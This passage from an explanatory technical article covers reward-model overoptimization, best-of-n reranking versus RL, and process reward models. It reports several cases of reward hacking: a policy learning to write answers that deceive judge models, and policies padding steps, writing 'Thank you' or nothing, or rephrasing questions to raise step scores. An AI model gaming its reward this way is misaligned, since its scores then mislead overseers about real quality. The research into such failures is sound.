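But the rising scores were misleading. When the researchers read the answers of the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to write answers that deceived judges instead of helping users. Its answers fooled gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers changed that judge's instructions to warn against them. They also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

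So the reasoning judges had probably picked up some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its strengths, and the policy found weaknesses that the judges and gpt-oss-120b shared. This also affects how much other experiments can show, because many of them treat a stronger model's score as true quality. After strong optimization, that score may no longer measure quality, so someone has to read the answers.

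### Strong optimization by reranking and by RL

Reranking also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy. From the density of the returned answer, n uⁿ⁻¹, the distance is

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, because each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many. Reranking with ordinary pool sizes is therefore fairly weak optimization. RL can go much further without drawing so many samples for each answer.

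In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of strong optimization with both methods. A reward model with six billion parameters served as true quality and labelled the training data for smaller ones. The researchers then optimized a GPT-3 policy against the small reward models. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gain in true quality followed

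- d(a − b·d) for reranking
- d(a − b·ln d) for RL.

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For reranking, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that d, where the distance in nats is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose the reranking formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they lost less to overoptimization.

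True quality rose and then fell more slowly with distance under RL than under reranking. This doesn't make RL safer, because some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting the score. At equal reward-model scores, Gao and colleagues found that RL at first gave less true quality than reranking but later reached a higher peak. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking with non-reasoning judges.

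The amount of preference data also limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain for answers with normally distributed quality. The bound is proportional to

√min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the distance in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, the bound stops rising unless there is more data. Ten times as much data then extends the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats, because the data enter through a logarithm.

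Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 and chose the best n up to 8,192. The peak gain fitted the square root of ln M closely, with an R² of 0.992 for their smallest reward model, though ln M fitted almost as well (0.990). They also reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers by exp(r/β), which approximates the best policy for RL with a KL penalty. The result fitted the same law, which suggests that strong optimization works similarly in best-of-n and RL if RL reaches its optimum. But they didn't train a policy with RL, so their test doesn't cover anything that can go wrong during training.

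### Rare but very large errors

Not every kind of error makes true quality fall under strong optimization. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An increase in the score then raises expected true quality by a share

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

of that increase. With equal variances, half of the rise in the score is real. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but never reverses it, so it can't explain the decline that they observed.

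*Heavy-tailed* errors, which are usually small but occasionally enormous, can explain such a decline. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the judge scores it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets a huge random bonus. Best-of-n returns an answer with a bonus whenever the pool contains one, and these answers have an average quality of zero. The expected quality of the returned answer rises from 1.74 for n = 16 to 2.27 for n = 100, then falls to 1.19 for n = 1,000 and almost zero for n = 10,000. A test with n = 16 would hardly reveal the problem.

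In RL, limiting the KL distance gives little protection against such errors. Making the answers with a bonus ten times as common, from 0.1% to 1%, moves the policy by only 0.014 nats. If the bonus is large enough, this raises the average score more than any real improvement could.

The same kind of error is behind a dispute over whether best-of-n is a good method. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Huang, Block and colleagues, constructs a case in which best-of-n's expected true reward falls short of the best policy's by at least an amount proportional to √n · ε, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. An answer with a probability of about 3/n appears in 95% of pools of n answers, but it is rare enough that its error can be proportional to √n · ε without raising the average squared error above ε². In this kind of case, sampling 100 times as many answers makes the guaranteed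 shortfall ten times as large.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure the win rate instead and reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They prove that with a well-chosen n, it achieves the best possible win rate under mild conditions, while earlier alternatives do not. Too large an n can still lead to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that prevents it.

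These results are compatible because a win rate counts a disastrous answer as a single loss, however bad it is, while the same answer can greatly lower an average reward. A developer of a chat assistant might reasonably care about the win rate, but in medicine the size of the worst errors matters more.

Both papers leave open how large n should be in a given system. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this question in a simplified model based on linear regression. In this model, the best n is finite if the judge's scoring criteria differ enough from the true ones. It can also be better to pick an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers more weight, than always to take the top one. This is similar to using a larger β in RL. Tests on grade-school maths, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct generating answers and Mistral-7B judging them, showed the same general pattern.

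### Answers that the judge has never scored

Reranking returns only answers that the starting policy sampled. With n samples, the probability of returning a particular answer is at most n times the policy's probability of giving it. If the policy gives an answer once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. Testing the judge on pools from the same policy therefore covers nearly all the answers that users will see.

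RL has no such limit. Suppose a judge scores that one-in-a-million answer 2 points above all the others. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million, so the best policy gives it more than 99% of the time. The policy might not sample the answer early in training, but it can reach it in stages, because each update changes which answers it samples next. The policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose quickly, which suggests that they took a long time to find their strategy.

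Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline in their experiments came from this drift from the reward model's training data. They give the example of a reward model trained on answers whose quality always rises with length. It may learn that longer is better, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data, even if the reward model ranked every answer in its test set correctly.

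Developers can reduce this risk by collecting judgments on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model during RL. Under the RL formula from Gao and colleagues, splitting the same total d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · ln k to the final true quality. They derived this result from their fitted curves and did not test it. The result also assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new policy's answers as the first was on the starting policy's.

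## Why can a process reward model help search and fail as an RL reward?

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often work well in search but have ruined policies in online RL. Search compares partial solutions at the same point and keeps the highest-scored ones, so only the order of the scores has to be right. RL normally adds up the scores along a solution, so their absolute values matter too, and a policy can raise its total by writing more steps.

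### What a step score can mean

Suppose a policy restates a problem, chooses a useful substitution and then makes an arithmetic slip. Its chance of reaching the right answer is 50% at the start, 50% after the restatement, 80% after the substitution and 10% after the slip. A step score could measure any of three things:

| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
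| Chooses a useful substitution | 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

A step's *correctness* is whether the step is right, its *value* is the chance of success after it, and its *progress* is how much it changes that chance.

Correctness labels originally came from people. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on single steps of maths solutions. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports that process reward models trained on such labels consistently beat *outcome reward models*, which score only the complete response. *FreePRM* (2025) notes that most developers train process reward models as classifiers, so the score is the probability that the step is correct.

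To produce value labels, a developer has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them succeeded. This rule is lenient because even a step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labelled correct. At a success rate of 30%, the chance is 94%. Using the share of successful continuations as the label would preserve the difference between a promising step and a nearly certain one.

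The value of a step also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may correct a wrong step, which gives that step a high value. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites work in which labels from a language-model judge produced better training data than sampled continuations did.

Progress is the difference between two values, so the same samples can supply it.

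Developers can also derive step scores from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) writes the reward for a whole solution as a log-ratio, as in the derivation of DPO, and trains a language model π_φ so that correct solutions get high rewards and incorrect ones get low rewards. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward splits into a score for each step:

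r(step) = β · Σ log [π_φ(token | earlier text) / π_ref(token | earlier text)],

where the sum covers the tokens in the step and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The running total works like a value, and each step's score is the change in it. Adding step labels from sampled continuations brought no further improvement. *FreePRM* uses outcomes more crudely, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes, by giving steps provisional labels according to whether the final answer was right.

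### Reranking by combined step scores

To rerank finished solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the best rule depends on what the scores mean. If they estimate whether each step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense, because a solution is sound only if all its steps are. If they are value scores, which estimate the chance of eventually reaching a right answer, the last one is already an estimate for the whole solution. Suppose one solution has values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 and another has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The product and the minimum both favour the second solution because it started with a higher value, although the first ends with a higher estimated chance of success.

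In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a value model on sampled continuations and found that its score at the last step worked best as the score for the whole solution. They then added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total, which combines reranking with a vote.

Reranking solutions by their step scores can be more accurate than taking a majority vote. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem, giving most weight to each solution's lowest step scores. On the MATH benchmark, a single solution was right 42.4% of the time, the majority vote 57.4% and the reranked choice 62.6%. On easier grade-school problems, the majority vote was right 89.7% of the time and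 the reranked choice 91.6%.

### Beam search

Beam search uses the scores before the solutions are complete. For example, it might keep the four highest-scoring of 16 partial solutions after every step, and the policy would then continue each of them in four ways.

At each selection, the search compares partial solutions with the same number of steps. If the process reward model scored the second step of every solution 0.3 too high, the search would still keep the same partial solutions. The scores therefore don't have to be comparable between step two and step ten, and their sum doesn't have to be meaningful.

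Snell and colleagues tested beam search on 500 problems from MATH, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the policy. They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-n easily exploited its errors. They suspect this happened because GPT-4, rather than PaLM 2-S*, had written the solutions in that dataset. When they used a process reward model trained on their own policy's continuations, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind.

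*Lookahead search*, the strongest form of search, generally performed worst with the same amount of compute. It writes up to three further steps before scoring a partial solution, which should make the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues attribute the poor results to exploitation of the process reward model's errors. Some of the solutions that search selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps.

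The effect depended on problem difficulty. On the easiest two of five levels, larger budgets made beam search worse. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, probably because the policy rarely found a correct solution without guidance. No method helped much on the hardest level. Choosing the search method by difficulty and budget roughly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

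*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) connects such losses to a general bias in which the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. If 16 partial solutions are equally good and the scoring errors are normally distributed, the winning score is too high by an average of 1.8 standard deviations of the error. With 256 partial solutions, the average is 2.8. Best-of-n selects the highest score once, while beam search selects high scores at every step. When an error ranks a worse partial solution above a better one, beam search may permanently discard the better one.

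A better-designed score can make beam search more reliable. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that ranking by value credits a step for the work before it. Suppose the latest step lowers one partial solution's value from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises another's from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value favors the first, although its latest step did harm. They therefore rank by value plus a multiple of progress, which keeps more varied solutions in the search. With Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, this search was over 8% more accurate than best-of-n with an outcome reward model. Using the new scores only to rerank finished solutions gained about 4% on the 9-billion-parameter model, so a large part of the benefit came from guiding the search. The paper's estimates of the saving in computation range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

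The grader and the search method also need to suit each other. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that the reward model affects both which partial solutions a search explores and which answer it finally chooses, and recommends choosing a search strategy to suit the reward model. In beam search, every general-purpose judge that Zhou and colleagues tested performed worse than a process reward model.

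Newer methods allocate computation more cleverly, but their tests don't always measure correctness. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) estimate how high the best continuations of each partial solution are likely to score, then sample more continuations of the promising partial solutions. With the same amount of computation, their method finds higher-scoring answers than best-of-n. A search that exploits scoring errors would too, so this result alone doesn't show that more of the answers are right.

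### Adding up scores in RL

In RL, a step's credit normally includes its own reward and all later ones:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where γ is a discount factor of 1 or slightly less. Suppose γ is 1, one solution has three steps scored 0.9, and another has six padded steps scored 0.6. The totals are 2.7 and 3.6, so RL prefers the padded solution. Reranking by the minimum (0.9 against 0.6) or by the product (0.73 against 0.05) would prefer the shorter one. The process reward model has scored the good steps higher in both cases.

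The level of the scores causes this problem. If every step scored 0.7 less, the better solution would win, with a total of 0.6 against −0.6 for the padded one. If every step scored 1 less, they would total −0.3 and −2.4, but a one-step answer originally scored 0.8 would get −0.2 and beat both. Summing step rewards therefore favours long solutions when the rewards are mostly positive and short ones when they are mostly negative. Subtracting the group's average total, as policy gradient methods do to calculate the advantage, doesn't correct this. The original totals of 2.7 and 3.6 average 3.15, so the padded solution still has a positive advantage.

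Gao, Xu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on maths problems. The reward was 5 for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores, so six superfluous steps scored 0.9 each added more reward than getting the answer right. On MATH, the policy's accuracy was 24.9% before RL and 30.6% after training with the outcome check alone. With step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

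The solutions had become much longer, and some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the process reward model gave such steps low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the solution's total, which reached 146. Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

Gao, Xu and colleagues also added an outcome reward model's score to the correctness check. Accuracy stayed at 30.6%, presumably because an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the exact answer is available.

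### Clipping and differences

One remedy is to limit the reward for extra steps. The *Clip* method of Gao, Xu and colleagues replaces each step score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Steps that score at least η get zero and the rest get a penalty, so padding can never raise the total reward.

The *Delta* method subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, giving r_k − r_{k+1}. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. If we add up these rewards from any step before the last onwards, the later scores cancel, so that step's credit is its own score plus the reward for the final answer.

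A progress reward gives each step the change in the estimated chance of success, v_k − v_{k−1}, where v_k is the estimate after step k. Over a solution of K steps, these rewards sum to v_K − v₀ because the values in between cancel. A policy therefore can't increase its total reward by lowering the estimate and then raising it again.

| Rule | Three steps scored 0.9 | Six padded steps scored 0.6 |
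|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Clip, η = 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Progress from a starting chance of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

All four alternatives restore the right order in this example. The last row treats the scores as values.

Progress rewards are a case of *potential-based shaping*, an older RL technique. If v_K is the same number for every finished solution, the process rewards add up to the same total whatever the policy writes. Only the outcome check then distinguishes finished solutions, so the best policy stays the same even if the intermediate estimates are wrong. Step rewards can still speed up learning by making the feedback on individual steps less noisy. But if v_K is the process reward model's own score for the finished solution, the policy can gain by ending with a solution that the model overrates.

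This guarantee doesn't apply to raw step scores added together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites it in favour of process reward models and also rates them as generally harder to hack than outcome reward models, but the experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues contradicts that rating.

Clip and Delta stabilised training. Together they gave a MATH accuracy of 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the outcome check alone. The combination improved on the outcome check for nearly all of the six models tested, but often only slightly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists both methods among the remedies for repetition and excessive length, along with step-level length penalties.

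### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues took their remedy from reranking, where the minimum often decides a solution's score. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps receive zero. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the credits are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. To implement this without rewriting the RL code, they multiply each score by a weight,

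exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and add up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

Three Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 8,000 maths problems, using process rewards, an outcome check, or process rewards with known answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before RL | Process rewards | Outcome check | Process rewards and 10% outcome checks |
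|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When training used the usual sum of process rewards, it collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average was around 30, well below its starting point. The process reward model had scored the opening planning steps higher than the steps that did the work, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. When training used the minimum process reward instead, the runs needed only about 30% as many training steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test.

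The figure of 53.3 overstates the benefit of combining the two signals. It depends on AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the combined method scored 82.5% and the outcome check 60%. Without that test, the combined method's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. On the other two models the lead stays at about 3.5 points, so the combination probably does help. All the results come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later in training.

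Later in training, process rewards alone still led to reward hacking. From step 270, the process reward rose while correctness fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model of this type reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening line can't reflect the lack of a solution after it. Cheng and colleagues found this reward hacking in every run without outcome checks.

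Using the lowest step score as the reward may itself encourage very short answers. If step scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward would average 0.14 for a six-step solution and 0.5 for a one-step solution. In a variant with a different baseline, the policy wrote its whole solution as one very long step, though Cheng and colleagues attribute that to the baseline, which penalised solutions with more steps.

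*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar outcome for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on process rewards alone led to reward hacking whether or not the process reward model had learned from labelled steps. Hacking began later with the unlabelled version, but the policy eventually learned to write one step and stop. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also trained policies on process rewards alone. These policies scored above 0.9 with an accuracy below 4%.

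Outcome checks don't remove every risk either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a combined run, the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that happened to end in the right answer. The checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur and colleagues look for step rewards that tell the policy something new. If the progress reward uses the policy's own chance of success, it adds nothing in expectation, because policy gradient training already credits each step with its effect on that chance. They therefore measure progress under a separate *prover* policy, which takes over after each step and tries to finish the solution. The credit for a step is

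Q(step) + α · A_prover(step),

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A_prover is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of the second term. A useful step can now earn credit even in a solution that fails.

The prover mustn't be too strong or too weak, because a prover that always succeeds or always fails can't distinguish a useful step from a useless one. One way to build a prover is to let the policy try K times and keep a correct solution if it finds one, which turns a chance of success p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the resulting gap between two rival steps' chances of success, in percentage points.

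| Policy's chances after the two steps | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 8 | 27 | 49 |
| 30% and 50% | 20 | 18 | 0 |

A stronger prover separates the steps better on the hard problem but erases the difference between them on the easier one. Setlur and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy's guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores over the policy's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the policy disagree about which steps help. The variance of these scores plays the same role for single steps as reward variance does for whole answers.

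The researchers trained Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on maths problems. Compared with outcome rewards alone, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though the policies overtook it early in training. With beam search, the trained policies could also solve problems that the starting policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

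In another of their tests, the reward for each step was a strong prover's chance of success after that step, rather than how much the step changed that chance. The policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. Rephrasing leaves a strong prover's chance of success high, so it earned a high reward, but it would have earned zero if the reward had measured the change.

The saving in iterations doesn't include the compute needed to label the steps. Labeling a ten-step solution by sampling eight continuations after each step takes 80 continuations, and a developer could use that compute for ordinary outcome-based training instead.

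### Updating the step rewards

A fixed process reward model gets less reliable as the policy's solutions move away from those the model was trained on. PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) keeps updating the step rewards during RL, using the log-ratio scores described above, which need only outcome labels. After each batch, an exact check marks the policy's new solutions as right or wrong, and the reward model trains on these labels before the next round. If the policy starts padding its solutions and gets wrong answers, the reward model is trained to score those solutions low. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups PRIME with methods that replace one sparse reward with more informative credit for single steps.

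In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 on the five benchmarks, while one that another group trained with outcome rewards alone averaged 48.0. The two models had the same base model but different training recipes, so the gap is weak evidence of what the step rewards contributed. Cheng and colleagues also point out that PRIME depends heavily on correct answers. It can make an outcome check more informative, but it can't substitute for a missing one.

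### DeepSeek-R1 and the work since

DeepSeek made the best-known decision against process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, lists them among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the system.

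DeepSeek found process reward models good at reranking answers and guiding search, but said that in large-scale RL their benefit was small compared with the extra computation. It gives no measurements in that passage, and adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. The experiments with progress rewards and minimum-based credit suggest that it can, at least for maths and policies with up to nine billion parameters. But both used outcome information for their best results, and neither tested training at DeepSeek's scale.

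In 2026, researchers mostly use process rewards as a supplement. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that using process reward models as the main reward is risky because policies exploit their systematic errors. It makes step-level supervision conditional on a verifier. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) trains agents that operate mobile apps, and replaces judgments of single steps with milestones that a program can verify.

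*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools and rewarded it for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome got worse. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The final score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, so most of the benefit was in avoiding harm. The model also reflected more often and reasoned at greater length.

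### When step rewards repay their risk

Step rewards can help most when successes are rare, because many groups of sampled solutions then contain no correct one, and an outcome check gives no signal for those groups. When the policy succeeds about half the time, few groups have identical outcomes, and step rewards mostly add finer credit within each solution. But when every solution in a group fails, the outcome check can't correct errors in the step scores either, so the policy can learn the process reward model's errors most easily on the problems where it fails most often.

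An outcome check is therefore the better choice when the policy already succeeds fairly often and its solutions are short. Step rewards are worth trying on long or hard tasks if a reliable outcome check covers at least some of the problems and the policy can't raise its total reward by adding steps. Their weight should fall once successes become common. Where no outcome check exists, as with most open-ended writing, the results of training on process rewards alone suggest using the process reward model only in search, where its errors can spoil an answer but can't change the policy.
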